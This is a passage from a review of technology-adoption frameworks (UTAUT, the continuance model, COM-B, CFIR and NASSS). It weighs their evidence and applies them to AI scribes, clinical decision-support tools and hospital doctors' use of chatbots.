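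UTAUT explained about 70 per cent of the variation in intention, the figure given in the paper's abstract, and 47 to 48 per cent of the variation in logged use. The 70 per cent figure depends on pooling all three questionnaires and adding more than 30 terms to let the effect of each belief vary with age, gender, experience and whether use was compulsory. Without those terms, the pooled model explained 27 to 30 per cent. In any single round of questionnaires, the full model explained 45 to 48 per cent of intention and about 40 per cent of use.

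UTAUT predicts that as people continue using a tool, ease of use will matter less, usefulness will matter just as much, and practical support will matter more. A simple interface may persuade a doctor to try an AI scribe, but a year later it should matter more whether the scribe helps and whether someone is available to fix technical problems. *Beyond willingness*, a study of pharmacists and AI decision support, found both of the direct paths to use that UTAUT proposes, one from intention (coefficient 0.676) and one from facilitating conditions (0.326).

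### Why continued use needs its own model

People can rely only on expectations when deciding whether to try a tool, but once they have used it, they can compare those expectations with experience to decide whether to keep it. Bhattacherjee built a model around this comparison in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (2001), borrowing from research on why customers buy a product again.

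The model starts with confirmation, which is how far the tool has met the user's expectations. Confirmation raises both satisfaction and perceived usefulness. Perceived usefulness also adds to satisfaction, and the two together produce the intention to continue using the tool. If an AI scribe saves two doctors 20 minutes a day each, the one whose manager promised an hour will be disappointed, while the one who expected nothing will be pleased. If the model is right, overselling a tool at launch attracts users but loses some of them later.

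Satisfaction can't explain first use, because people can't be satisfied with a tool they have never used. The practical reasons for never trying a tool also differ from those for stopping or using it only partly, so a hospital could remove the first set of obstacles without fixing the second. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* describes an American health system where about half of those with access tried the scribe. Among the reasons for never trying it were having no iPhone, not knowing that the tool was available and having no time to set it up. Reasons for stopping or using it only partly included wordy drafts, errors, and editing that took longer than the old way of writing notes.

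The evidence for the continuance model is consistent but narrow. Bhattacherjee wrote to 1,000 online customers of one bank and got 122 replies. The data supported all five of the model's paths, and the model explained 41 per cent of the variation in the intention to continue. *Continuance Intention on Using Mobile Banking Applications* (Vedadi and Warkentin, 2016) repeated the study with 256 American students. All five paths were again supported, and the model explained 67 per cent of the variation.

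Both studies surveyed current users of the service, so they missed anyone who had already stopped using it. They also measured the intention to continue but not actual continued use. Vedadi and Warkentin call such one-off surveys preliminary evidence and note that a later version of the model adds habit.

Users may also misjudge whether an AI scribe has met their expectations, as the UCSF physicians misjudged how much time they had saved. According to a Newcastle University reference page, *expectation confirmation theory*, people may rely on their initial expectations when a complex technology's performance is hard to judge. A doctor who expected a scribe to save her time could therefore stay satisfied with it for a long time even if it saved her none.

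### COM-B and the allied health clinicians

COM-B covers a person's circumstances as fully as their beliefs. It treats a behaviour (the B) as the result of capability, opportunity and motivation. Capability includes knowledge and skill. Opportunity can be physical, such as equipment or a quiet room, or social, such as the support of colleagues. Motivation can be reflective, as when someone weighs up a tool's value, or automatic, as with curiosity or unease. A companion scheme, the behaviour change wheel, matches each kind of gap to remedies, such as training for a lack of skill or a change to the surroundings for a lack of opportunity.

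In *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health*, Ryan, Hattingh and colleagues (2026) applied COM-B to a public health service on Australia's Gold Coast. Allied health covers professions such as physiotherapy, social work, psychology and dietetics. The service employed about 1,600 allied health clinicians, about 280 of whom had access to an AI scribe when the study began in August 2025. The researchers analysed 97 questionnaires, 58 from clinicians who used the scribe ("adopters") and 39 from those who did not. They also interviewed 22 users and five non-users.

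| What non-users reported | COM-B component | Share of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| No time to explore it or sign up | Social opportunity | 54% |
| Doubts about reliability | Reflective motivation | 44% |
| Concerns about accuracy | Reflective motivation | 38% |
| Unsure what it does or how it works | Psychological capability | 38% |
| Waiting to hear from others who had tried it | Social opportunity | 33% |
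| Concerns about privacy or data security | Reflective motivation | 31% |
| Not confident with new technology | Psychological capability | 26% |
| Uneasy about new tools or approaches | Automatic motivation | 15% |

The interviews add detail that a questionnaire would probably miss. One clinician found it harder to try the scribe because many of the places the team visits have poor reception. The same clinician treats many people with eating disorders and feared that they would hold back in front of a recorder. The clinician chose carefully whom to ask at first, but found that it wasn't a problem. Another said they would probably not use the scribe with patients whose delusions involve listening devices.

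Training and encouragement did not clearly separate users from non-users. Of the non-users, 74 per cent said they had been offered the online training. Managers had encouraged 64 per cent of users and 54 per cent of non-users to try the scribe, and Ryan and colleagues infer that other factors may have mattered more. The groups are too small to settle this, because the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Encouragement might make a large difference or none.

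Lack of time is the most striking result, but the researchers asked users and non-users mostly different questions, so users may have been just as busy. The study also shows how hard it is to refute COM-B. Ryan and colleagues mark 17 of their 21 determinants as both barriers and enablers, often because something helps when present and hinders when absent. Someone planning a rollout can use the list to check that rooms, microphones and time are available, but it does not predict which clinicians will start. The study also did not follow anyone to see who kept going.

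### The missing test: intention, then logged use

The most direct test of these models would be to ask clinicians how much they intend to use an AI tool, then check the software's log months later to see how much they used it. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, although several came close.

*AI in Fracture Detection* reports a UTAUT survey of 92 physicians, taken before anyone had used the software in a randomised trial of a tool that helps to spot broken bones. All four UTAUT factors predicted intention, including facilitating conditions, which in the original theory affect only use. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, all 46 clinicians in a scribe pilot completed a questionnaire before they started. The health record then tracked their use, which stayed consistent from week to week. With one added question about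 intention, a pilot like this could supply the missing test of whether intention predicts use. But its participants had all signed up for a scribe, so their intentions would probably differ too little to predict much.

Intentions alone are an uncertain guide to future use. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, found that 14 per cent used an AI scribe and another 39 per cent intended to adopt one soon. If all of them did, use would nearly quadruple. *Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence*, a Saudi survey, found that 71.6 per cent of health workers were willing to use AI but only 37.0 per cent thought their organisation provided adequate resources and support. UTAUT would predict that many of these willing workers will not become users.

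### What beliefs leave out

Critics object that most of this evidence is self-reported and collected on one occasion. If the same questionnaire measures both belief and use, people who like the software may rate everything highly, and the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. A single survey also cannot show which came first. People may use a tool because they find it useful, or come to find it useful because they have used it, as the continuance model suggests. Samples are often poor as well. Williams, Rana and Dwivedi (2015) found in *The unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT)* that the most common limitation in UTAUT studies was reliance on a single subject or a biased sample.

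The other part of the objection is that colleagues, employers and workload also shape adoption. Colleagues recommend tools, employers forbid them, and a full clinic leaves no time to learn them. National figures give this some support. Health Data Management's *Clinicians increasingly turn to AI as timely relief for burdensome tasks* reports on American Medical Association surveys in which physicians' professional use of AI doubled between 2023 and 2026, to more than 80 per cent. Over the same period, the share who believed AI improves their ability to care for patients rose from 65 per cent to just over three-quarters. Something other than belief must have changed, most obviously the supply of tools. The comparison is loose, though, because acceptance models concern beliefs about a particular product, and the survey question was about AI in general.

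Defenders can point to the original UTAUT study, which measured beliefs three times and took use from system logs. Its results therefore cannot be explained by asking about beliefs and use in the same questionnaire, or by users misremembering their use. Intentions stated straight after training, when employees had barely begun using the system, predicted the next month's use about as well as later intentions predicted later use. This is good evidence that intentions help predict what people will do. It also answers critics who might argue that stated intentions merely reflect how heavily people already use a system. Researchers have also used repeated surveys to study AI tools, as in *Preservice Special Education Teachers’ Acceptance of an AI-Based Microteaching Evaluation* (Lee, Yoo and Lee, 2026), a before-and-after study of Korean trainee teachers.

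Defenders add that UTAUT includes colleagues and organisations, under social influence and facilitating conditions. This reply is weaker, because UTAUT measures them only through each employee's perceptions. For one item, employees rate whether a specific person is available to help with difficulties, and their answers may reflect how well they know the workplace as much as how good the help is. No item directly covers whether people have time to learn the system, the barrier that non-users on the Gold Coast reported most. Researchers using frameworks such as CFIR examine the organisation itself.

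The objection therefore holds for most acceptance surveys but not the best one. Even that survey left about half of the variation in use unexplained, and the systems it covered were ordinary business software that an employer had chosen and introduced with training.

### Hospital doctors who use chatbots ahead of policy

In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues surveyed all 70 hospitalists (clinicians who look after patients on the wards) at a large teaching hospital in Atlanta in August and September 2025. The hospital had neither endorsed nor blocked any AI tool. Of the 54 who replied, 36 (67 per cent) used AI in clinical work. Because 16 did not reply, the true share among all 70 could be anywhere from 51 to 74 per cent.

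A larger survey produced almost the same figure. Bressman and Auerbach (2026), in *Use of large language models by academic hospitalists*, report that 67.1 per cent of respondents at eight American institutions had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in clinical practice at least once. Only a minority used one daily while seeing patients. In Atlanta, too, most users said they rarely used AI for most tasks, typically turning to it for an occasional question about an uncommon side effect or to list possible diagnoses. "Rarely" is hard to interpret because Bagla and colleagues didn't say whether respondents should count all patients or only those for whom the task arose.

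Usefulness and ease of use explain much of this pattern. In Atlanta, 28 of the 36 users relied mainly on OpenEvidence, a chatbot that draws on medical journals and is free to verified American clinicians, while four relied mainly on ChatGPT. Of the 18 non-users, 14 preferred other resources such as PubMed, seven doubted AI's accuracy and none mentioned cost. Only four cited lack of time, a much smaller share than on the Gold Coast. This may be because a doctor can ask a chatbot a question in a minute, whereas a scribe requires training, a suitable room and the patient's consent.

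The lack of organisational support is less of a problem for UTAUT than it seems, because in that model facilitating conditions matter more as users gain experience. UTAUT would therefore roughly predict widespread first use without a policy, followed by little daily use. The same pattern would appear if doctors simply had few questions that needed a chatbot.

The choice of tool is harder for UTAUT to explain, because the model was built to predict whether people use a given system. Bagla and colleagues know of no formal recommendation in the department, and suspect that word of mouth or marketing may have played a part in ways that traditional adoption models miss. They did not ask how anyone had found OpenEvidence. Many doctors could also have chosen it independently, since a free medical tool is attractive. Doctors may agree less than the Atlanta survey suggests, because it recorded only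 each person's main tool. Across the eight institutions, 88.9 per cent of users had used OpenEvidence, but 58.5 per cent had used ChatGPT as well.

A lack of clear rules affected use. In the survey by Bressman and Auerbach, 48.6 per cent named uncertainty about institutional policy as a barrier, almost as many as the 49.8 per cent who named lack of trust in the answers. In Atlanta, seven of the 18 non-users said that the hospital had not endorsed AI or made it available. TAM leaves out such institutional factors entirely, so these large shares support its critics.

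Acceptance models also explain only whether people use a tool, not how well they use it. *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI*, Maw, Pandita and Burden's commentary on the Atlanta survey, warns against treating adoption as success. It cites a randomised trial in which access to a chatbot did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the chatbot alone did better than the doctors. In a later trial, doctors who had training and a set order for consulting the AI became markedly more accurate.

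Neither hospitalist survey measured intentions or followed people over time, so the surveys can illustrate the acceptance models but not test them. Better data will be difficult to get. A hospital that buys a scribe can ask for its usage logs, which the studies in the last section used, but when a doctor uses a free chatbot, the supplier keeps the record of the questions.

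## The setting: which features of an organisation help or hinder a tool

On the Gold Coast, 54 per cent of the clinicians who had not used an AI scribe said they had no time to explore it or sign up. Their lack of time has as much to do with their employer as with the clinicians themselves. CFIR, one of the most widely used frameworks for studying the organisation's role, is a catalogue of factors that help or hinder implementation. Laura Damschroder and colleagues developed it at the Veterans Health Administration (VA), the public health system for American veterans.

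### The five domains

Damschroder, Aron and colleagues (2009), in *Fostering implementation of health services research findings into practice*, merged 19 published theories and models into the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR). The theories overlapped heavily but used different terms, so they combined factors that differed only in name and separated ideas that some theories had treated as one. The last seven models they reviewed added nothing new. CFIR calls its determinants "constructs" and sorts them into five domains, shown here under their current names.

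| Domain | What it covers | Examples of constructs |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | The tool itself | Evidence base (how strong the proof is that it works); complexity; cost |
| Outer setting | The world around the organisation | Financing; policies and laws; market pressure (competing with or copying similar organisations) |
| Inner setting | The organisation or unit that uses the tool | Compatibility (fit with workflows and systems); relative priority (importance compared with other projects); communications |
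| Individuals | The people involved, by role and characteristics | High-level leaders; opportunity; motivation |
| Implementation process | What people do to put the tool in place | Assessing needs; engaging staff; reflecting and evaluating |

Most of these constructs depend on what people at the site believe. Damschroder and colleagues argue that local staff's opinion of the evidence for a tool is what affects implementation, even if an expert panel considers that evidence excellent. They also warn against applying the whole list to every project, and acknowledge that CFIR does not specify how its constructs interact. They meant it to give other researchers constructs for building and testing theories.

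### What the 2022 revision changed

*The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback* (Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues, 2022) draws on a survey of researchers who had published work using CFIR. Of the 334 contacted, 134 completed the survey. Half thought CFIR was easy for implementation researchers to use, but only 16 per cent thought it was easy for anyone else. More than half (58 per cent) found it more complicated than necessary, although most of these agreed only "partially". Nearly all suggested changes or additions, and the framework's list of constructs grew from 39 to 67, counting subconstructs.

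Several of the changes matter for AI tools:

- The outer setting had a single construct for external policies and incentives. The revision divides it into several, including laws, financing and three kinds of outside pressure.
- Information technology infrastructure now has its own entry in the inner setting.
- The individuals domain uses the three parts of COM-B (capability, opportunity and motivation) and adds need. It also lists roles, from senior leaders to the people who receive the service.
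- Patients' needs moved out of the outer setting, where critics thought they looked peripheral.
- "Implementation climate" and "readiness for implementation" are no longer constructs, because researchers could not agree which determinants they consist of.

Each definition now begins with "the degree to which", so it is easier to turn into a rating. A five-step manual, *The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) User Guide* (Reardon, Damschroder and colleagues, 2025), followed three years later.

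### How researchers rate a site

*Evaluation of a large-scale weight management program* (Damschroder and Lowery, 2013) compares organisations by rating each construct from −2 to +2 at each site. The sign shows whether the construct helped or hindered implementation. A rating of −2 or +2 requires concrete examples from at least two interviewees, while general remarks without examples get −1 or +1. Zero means that the construct had no influence, that its good and bad effects cancelled out, or that credible interviewees contradicted each other. The analysts record a construct as missing if the interviews did not cover it.

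Take an invented hospital that has just bought software to predict which ward patients are about to deteriorate. A researcher interviews managers, doctors and nurses about the purchase and codes their answers like this:

| What interviewees report | Construct | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive and the finance director each name a rival hospital that had just bought the software. | Market pressure (outer setting) | +2 |
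| Two doctors each describe a patient whose decline the existing warning score missed. | Tension for change (inner setting) | +2 |
| The medical director thinks the published results look good but gives no details. | Evidence base (innovation) | +1 |
| The chief nurse says in passing that ward staff are keen. | Motivation of those who will use it (individuals) | +1 |
| The finance director calls the price affordable and the chief nurse disagrees. | Cost (innovation) | 0 |
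| The head of IT and a nurse explain that vital signs reach the record hours late. | Information technology infrastructure (inner setting) | −2 |
| Two nurses recall that nobody asked what they needed before the hospital signed. | Assessing needs (implementation process) | −2 |

These ratings add up to +2, but the total is meaningless because CFIR does not specify how much each construct counts. The late vital signs did not prevent the purchase, but they could make the software useless on the wards because it would be predicting from old data. Market pressure from a rival's purchase may persuade a board to buy, but it gives a nurse no reason to act on an alert. The researcher therefore has to decide first whether to use the ratings to explain the purchase or the later use. To find out which factor was decisive, the researcher would also need at least one similar hospital that declined to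 buy.

The scale is meant to capture how strongly a construct affects the site, but the rating depends partly on how many people mention the construct and how concretely they talk about it. *Explaining site-level fidelity within a national initiative* (2025), a VA study of a patient safety guidebook, rates a barrier −1 if one informant identifies it and −2 if two do. Under this rule, a fatal fault in the data feed that only one engineer knows about would count as a weaker barrier than a minor annoyance that two nurses mention.

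### AI decision support in real use

*Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) is a scoping review, which maps the available evidence without grading its quality. The reviewers searched five databases up to May 2022, screened 10,875 records, assessed 494 articles in full and kept 13. Most of the others did not report putting a system into use, or described it in too little detail. Only nine of the 13 stated what had helped or hindered implementation. The reviewers extracted 28 determinants from these and sorted them by CFIR domain.

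| Domain | Barriers | Facilitators |
|---|---|---|
| Inner setting | 6 | 2 |
| Innovation | 5 | 3 |
| Individuals | 4 | 0 |
| Outer setting | 1 | 1 |
| Implementation process | 0 | 6 |

Common barriers were algorithms that clinicians could not interpret, poor or badly managed data, tools that did not fit clinical work, and users who lacked skill or motivation. Projects went better when the team asked users early and repeatedly what they needed, involved them in the work, won the support of respected colleagues, and had strong evidence for the tool.

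In the table, everything about the process helped and everything about individuals hindered, which is suspicious. The people who install a system often write the report on it, and they may credit their own planning and blame the users. The reviewers acknowledge that failed and abandoned projects are probably underrepresented. That may be why cost is not among the determinants, since a hospital that couldn't afford a system would not have reached the stage these studies describe.

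The results are also weak evidence about current AI, because the review counts software that follows written rules as AI. Four of the nine studies covered systems without machine learning. One of them, a 2004 report on blood pressure software at three American medical centres, supplied evidence for 10 of the 19 constructs the review found. For five of these, including planning and opinion leaders, it was the only source.

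Other reviews find similar gaps. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) covers 31 papers on implementing AI decision support. Twenty-two examined the views of the people affected, and only three evaluated whether implementation was feasible. Among the studies in *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (2025), one described the tool's users and none reported implementation costs.

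*AI-Enabled Digital Health Tool Implementation in Clinical Practice Settings* (2026), a review of reviews, adds constructs for the quality of an AI tool's data and for how transparent its reasoning is. Data quality is hard to place in CFIR, which treats the innovation and the inner setting as separate domains. A prediction model may be accurate in a hospital that records vital signs promptly and inaccurate in one that records them late, so its performance depends partly on the hospital.

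Researchers have begun to use CFIR to study particular AI tools. *Applying an AI Decision Support Device During Cervical Cancer Screening* (2026) uses the framework to analyse a device at screening sites in Bangladesh and Uganda. It covers the evidence for the device and its advantages, design and cost; preparation, training and monitoring at the sites; and the regulations and funding around them. Its outer setting includes the screening facility. In the scoping review, the facility would often be the inner setting, and the outer setting is the hospital or health system around it. CFIR lets researchers choose where to draw this boundary, so a finding that "the outer setting mattered" can refer to a clinic in one study and a national health system in another.

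*Barriers and Facilitators to AI Implementation in Intensive Care Units in China* (2026), an interview study with nurse managers, rates AI's relative advantage at +2 and its complexity and cost at −2. Because each construct has one rating for the whole group, the ratings cannot show whether units that use AI heavily differ from other units, or whether cost stops anyone from using AI. Some researchers use other frameworks, as Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues (2026) did in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, a study of physicians at one American university health system.

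### The objection that CFIR explains nothing

Varsi, Ekstedt and colleagues raise the main objection to CFIR in *Using the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research to Identify Barriers and Facilitators* (2015): it gives all its constructs equal weight, so it does not show a hospital which few to prioritise. Because it has so many constructs, it can also explain almost any result after the event.

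Researchers can study which features of an organisation matter by rating constructs at sites that succeeded and sites that failed, then checking which ratings differ. Damschroder and Lowery did this for MOVE!, a weight-management programme that the VA sent to 155 medical centres. In the programme's second year, many centres had no participants, while the most successful had 37 for every 1,000 eligible veterans. Damschroder and Lowery chose two centres that had implemented the programme well, two that had implemented it badly and one that was recovering from a failed start. They interviewed 24 staff and assessed 31 constructs, leaving out the individuals domain.

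Ten constructs strongly distinguished the successful centres from the unsuccessful ones. Six belonged to the inner setting: communications, tension for change, relative priority, goals and feedback, learning climate (whether staff feel safe to try things) and leaders' engagement. The other four were relative advantage, attention to patients' needs, planning, and reflecting and evaluating. At one successful centre, the team met every two weeks to discuss problems. At an unsuccessful one, nobody told the coordinator that the centre had hired her replacement. Elsewhere in the programme, some patients arrived expecting a film or a dance class.

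Some constructs did not separate the successful centres from the unsuccessful ones. One unsuccessful centre had a capable coordinator, an active physician champion, good materials and a programme that staff found easy to adapt. It scored +2 on all four, but −2 on communications, relative priority and resources. Staff there were under pressure to treat veterans returning from Iraq, so weight loss was a lower priority. Having a champion was not enough at this centre, although the scoping review recommends clinical champions for AI decision support.

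This is better evidence than a list of barriers from one site, but four centres are very few for so many constructs. If ratings were random and never tied, both successful centres would outscore both unsuccessful ones on an average of one construct in six, or nearly five of the 28 that had enough data. Damschroder and Lowery found 12, well above five, though two of them separated the centres only weakly. However, the ratings for each centre came from the same few interviews, so one demoralised team could have lowered many of them together.

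Another problem is that the interviews took place after the programme had started, and leaders may take an interest in a programme because it is going well. Damschroder and Lowery recommend that raters should not know which sites succeeded.

### Do the same constructs matter elsewhere?

Varsi and colleagues used the same method in five units of a Norwegian university hospital that let patients send secure messages to staff. Four units told more than about 60 per cent of eligible patients about the service, and the fifth told no more than about 15 per cent. The researchers gathered the views of 17 staff and found 12 constructs that distinguished the fifth unit from the others. The six that did so strongly were trialability, tension for change, compatibility, relative priority, available resources and planning.

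Only one unit had low use, so the findings may reflect that unit's peculiarities. Its staff said their patients already had close contact by phone and in person, and some staff did not consider nurse-led research real research. Chance could also have produced some of the 12 differences. By chance alone, any one of the five units would come out lowest on about a fifth of the 28 constructs, or between five and six.

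Staff in the four successful units said they had enough time, while those in the fifth worried that they did not. But patients sent only 133 messages in 19 to 23 months, little more than one per unit per month. Telling patients about the service also took time. Even so, the ratings for resources probably reflect how staff felt about the extra task as well as how busy they were.

Varsi and colleagues then compared their results with those for MOVE! and for a Californian housing programme for people with serious mental illness. Of CFIR's 39 constructs at the time, 24 distinguished high from low implementation in at least one study, but only two did so in all three: patients' needs and resources, and available resources.

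That is hardly more than chance would produce. The studies identified 12, 12 and 15 distinguishing constructs. If each set had been drawn at random from the 39, one or two constructs would appear in all three on average (39 × 12/39 × 12/39 × 15/39 = 1.4). Another 11 constructs distinguished sites in exactly two studies, compared with about nine expected by chance. So although each study found differences between its own sites, together they provide little support for a core set of constructs that matters everywhere.

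Weight-loss classes, secure messages and supported housing make different demands on an organisation, so their success may depend on different factors. That would explain why CFIR has no fixed weights. It would also mean that a hospital buying an AI tool cannot use a study of weight-loss classes to decide how much weight to give each factor.

Communications may be an exception. They distinguished sites in the MOVE! and Californian studies, though not in Norway, and *Explaining site-level fidelity within a national initiative* found that networks and communications distinguished VA sites that followed the patient safety guidebook closely from those that did not. Two of these three studies come from the same health system, so the pattern may not hold outside it. It is still worth testing with AI tools, particularly because *AI-Enabled Digital Health Tool Implementation in Clinical Practice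 Settings* did not find communications or relative priority in any of the reviews it covered. The many findings about algorithms and data may reflect what researchers chose to study.

### How seldom researchers check outcomes

Most CFIR studies cannot help show which features of an organisation matter. *A systematic review of the use of the Consolidated Framework* (Kirk, Kelley and colleagues, 2016) found 429 articles that cited the 2009 paper, but only 26 were empirical studies that used CFIR in their methods or findings. Eleven of these examined any outcome, and six tested whether constructs were associated with one. Only three explained how they had chosen their constructs. Damschroder co-wrote the review, so this criticism comes partly from CFIR's own developers.

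The review also gives a good example of how a list of factors can help even without weights. Before launching a programme for monitoring blood pressure at home, one team used CFIR to interview staff about likely barriers. They learned that many clinics lacked the in-house pharmacist the programme depended on, and began to redesign it. The team didn't need a theory of implementation to see that the programme would fail without a pharmacist, but they did need to ask whether clinics had one.

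One problem was that CFIR had no outcomes of its own. Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Conceptualizing outcomes for use with the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR)*, usually called the outcomes addendum. It separates implementation outcomes, such as whether nurses use a prediction tool, from innovation outcomes, such as whether fewer patients die. CFIR constructs are meant to predict or explain only implementation outcomes.

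The addendum also separates forecasts from events:

| Forecast | Event | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adoptability | Adoption | Leaders decide to put the tool in place, or staff decide to use it |
| Implementability | Implementation | The tool is in place or in use |
| Sustainability | Sustainment | The tool stays in place or in use over the long term |

Proctor and colleagues count acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility as outcomes, but this scheme treats them as predictors. A survey in which nurses call a tool acceptable would therefore be a predictor of use rather than evidence that implementation has succeeded. For the invented hospital, the addendum would count the purchase as adoption by its leaders and treat adoption by the nurses as a separate question.

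These distinctions make CFIR easier to test, but it still has no weights for its constructs and does not explain how one affects another. The objection is therefore right about the framework itself, though comparisons between sites show that researchers can use it to look for explanations. NASSS, a later framework, instead rates how complex a project is.

There is especially little evidence on lasting use. Some users complained that CFIR's process domain ended with reflecting and evaluating, too early to cover long-term change. The MOVE! study took place within two years of the programme's launch, and the Norwegian service ran only as long as the research project, with the research team available to help. Neither study shows which constructs keep a tool in use once special support has ended.

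AI scribes and decision support tools would allow a stronger test because the software can record use in the same way at every site. Researchers could rate a few dozen hospitals before launch, publish their predictions, and compare the predictions with usage logs a year after the launch team leaves.

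## Complexity: why a successful pilot may not spread

NASSS stands for nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up (growth within an organisation), spread (transfer to other places) and sustainability. Unlike CFIR, it offers a rough rule for how problems combine: the more parts of a project are complex, the less likely the project is to grow and last.

Trisha Greenhalgh, a primary care researcher at Oxford, and her colleagues built NASSS to explain why health technologies that do well in a small demonstration often go no further. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) cites a national audit of telehealth (care at a distance) in Norway. Three-quarters of hospitals had adopted telehealth in principle, but in 2013 participating specialties used it for fewer than 1 per cent of their outpatient consultations.

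### Seven domains and three ratings

NASSS rates each of its seven domains as simple, complicated or complex. Something simple has few parts and behaves predictably. Something complicated has many interacting parts but is still predictable. Something complex changes in ways nobody can fully foresee, and studying its parts separately does not explain it. In *Analysing the role of complexity in explaining the fortunes of technology programmes*, Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2018) compare the three to making a sandwich, building a rocket and raising a child. A serious condition can still be simple, such as a blood clot in a deep vein, which is dangerous but well understood and straightforward to treat.

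| Domain | Simple if | Complex if |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Doctors understand the illness and can predict its course | The illness is poorly understood, unpredictable or high risk |
| Technology | It works on its own, is dependable and is easy to replace | It must fit closely into other complex systems, or often fails |
| Value | The developer has a sound business case, and the tool is safe, effective and affordable | The business case is implausible, or the tool may well be unsafe, ineffective or unaffordable |
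| Adopters | Staff, patients and carers need not change what they do | It threatens professional identity or jobs, or patients must make difficult judgements |
| Organisation | It is well led, has spare resources and needs no new routines | Resources are severely short, or new routines clash with old ones |
| Wider context | Funding and regulation are in place | There are awkward legal or financial obstacles, or professional bodies object |
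| Adaptation over time | The tool and the service can change as needs change | There are major barriers to further change |

Greenhalgh and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier frameworks. Few of these covered whether a technology was worth introducing, and some were based on a textbook patient with one clear-cut illness. NASSS therefore has domains for the technology's value and the patient's condition. The 2017 version divides the seven domains into 19 questions and the 2018 version into 25, but there is no formula for combining the answers within a domain.

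### Six programmes and one prediction

The evidence behind NASSS comes from six British technology programmes, which the researchers followed for up to three years in more than 20 organisations. They gathered over 400 hours of observation, 165 semi-structured interviews and 200 documents. The programmes had very different results:

- Video consultations: two of four hospital and community services came to hold about 20 per cent of follow-up consultations by video. One gave up and one paused.
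- GPS trackers for people with cognitive impairment who wander: staff in one London borough judged 11 people suitable, seven agreed, and three were still using a tracker after 18 months.
- Pendant alarms, which call for help at the press of a button: these were in widespread use at both sites.
- Home monitoring for heart failure: clinicians' engagement varied across the six hospitals in a trial, and slow broadband ruled out more than half of the potential participants at one site.
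- Software for families organising a relative's care: fewer than five families actively used one product, while a charity's app had more than 1,000.
- A shared database for spotting patients at risk of hospital admission: staff used it routinely, but often bypassed it in favour of their own judgement and conversations.

The framework's central prediction came from these cases. Greenhalgh and colleagues found that programmes with complicated domains were difficult but not impossible to implement, while those with "complexity in multiple NASSS domains rarely, if ever, became mainstreamed". They add that nobody can firmly predict which elements will be critical in a given project or how they will interact.

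The prediction is vague because "multiple" could mean two domains or five, and the framework does not define how widely a programme must be used to count as mainstream. The six programmes also helped to shape the framework, so their fit with it is not independent evidence. Colleagues who tried a near-final version on ten other programmes found it helpful, but they were checking whether it seemed sensible and did not test whether it forecast results.

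Even among the six, pendant alarms fit the prediction poorly. Almost all their users had several overlapping needs, and the service relied on relatives and call-centre staff who knew them well. At least two domains therefore look complex, yet the alarms were mainstream. The 2018 paper widens the prediction to say that programmes with several complex domains did not become mainstream "or, if mainstreamed, did not deliver key intended outputs". This wording fits the shared database, which was in routine use but did not produce the expected savings. It might also cover alarms that clients failed to press in an emergency. But the wider wording makes the prediction much harder to refute, because few technologies deliver everything their promoters intended.

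### Rating an AI scribe and an imaging tool

The ratings below illustrate how the 2017 criteria might apply to an AI scribe and to a tool that marks possible abnormalities on chest scans, both in an ordinary public hospital.

| Domain | AI scribe | Imaging tool |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Complicated: it covers almost every illness, and some visits, such as those with an interpreter, need extra care | Complicated: many marks on a chest scan are harmless, and it can be hard to tell which matter |
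| Technology | Complicated: it needs a link to the health record, and its drafts contain errors | Complex: it must work with scanners, image archives and reporting software |
| Value | Complicated: trials show modest time savings that vary by product | Complicated: accuracy in tests is good, but the benefit in daily work is uncertain |
| Adopters | Complicated: clinicians must learn to check drafts, and patients must accept being recorded | Complex: it does part of the work that defines a radiologist's job |
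| Organisation | Complicated: it needs a budget and training, but one clinician can start without changing colleagues' routines | Complex: several professions must agree on who acts on the result |
| Wider context | Complex: a new function can make it a medical device, and liability is unsettled | Complicated: regulators have approved such tools, but liability for errors is unclear |
| Adaptation over time | Simple: users can edit drafts and choose their visits, and suppliers can update the software | Complicated: a major change to the algorithm may need fresh approval |

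The scribe has one complex domain and the imaging tool has three, so the scribe should spread more easily. However, another rater could reasonably rate the domains differently. For adopters, the imaging tool is simple in that it requires nothing from patients, but complex in that it may threaten radiologists' professional identity, and NASSS does not specify which should decide the rating. Someone worried about errors in notes might also rate the scribe's value as complex, which would give it two complex domains. Anyone rating a scribe today also knows that scribes have spread, and may therefore lean towards rating them as simple.

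### The complexity assessment tools

NASSS began as a framework for academic analysis. Greenhalgh, Maylor and colleagues merged it with a questionnaire from business research to make it useful to project teams, as they describe in *The NASSS-CAT Tools for Understanding, Guiding, Monitoring, and Researching Technology Implementation Projects* (2020). CAT stands for complexity assessment tool. After seven workshops with 50 people, including clinicians, patients and technology executives, they produced four versions: a three-page taster, a long form for early planning, a 35-item form for tracking a project's complexity over time, and a set of interview prompts.

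In the long form, a team describes the project in its own words, then marks questions in each domain as complex, not complex, unknown or not applicable. The number of questions marked complex indicates how complex the domain is, according to *Exploring the Role of Complexity in Health Care Technology Bottom-Up Innovations*, which applied the form retrospectively to four Swedish projects. The team then plans how to reduce each source of complexity, or cope with those it can't reduce.

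An early version of the tool had its first trial in Gothenburg, where a psychiatric service was developing a digital dashboard for people with schizophrenia. Eleven managers, programmers and clinicians spent a day mapping the project. They found that staff and patients were keen but that every other domain was highly complex. The resulting recommendations included starting with the simpler functions and giving the project its own budget. *Using Complexity Assessment to Inform the Development and Deployment*, a study of this pilot, reports that the exercise drew attention to domains the team might otherwise have neglected. This is evidence that the tool helps people plan, but it does not show that the tool's ratings predict what will happen.

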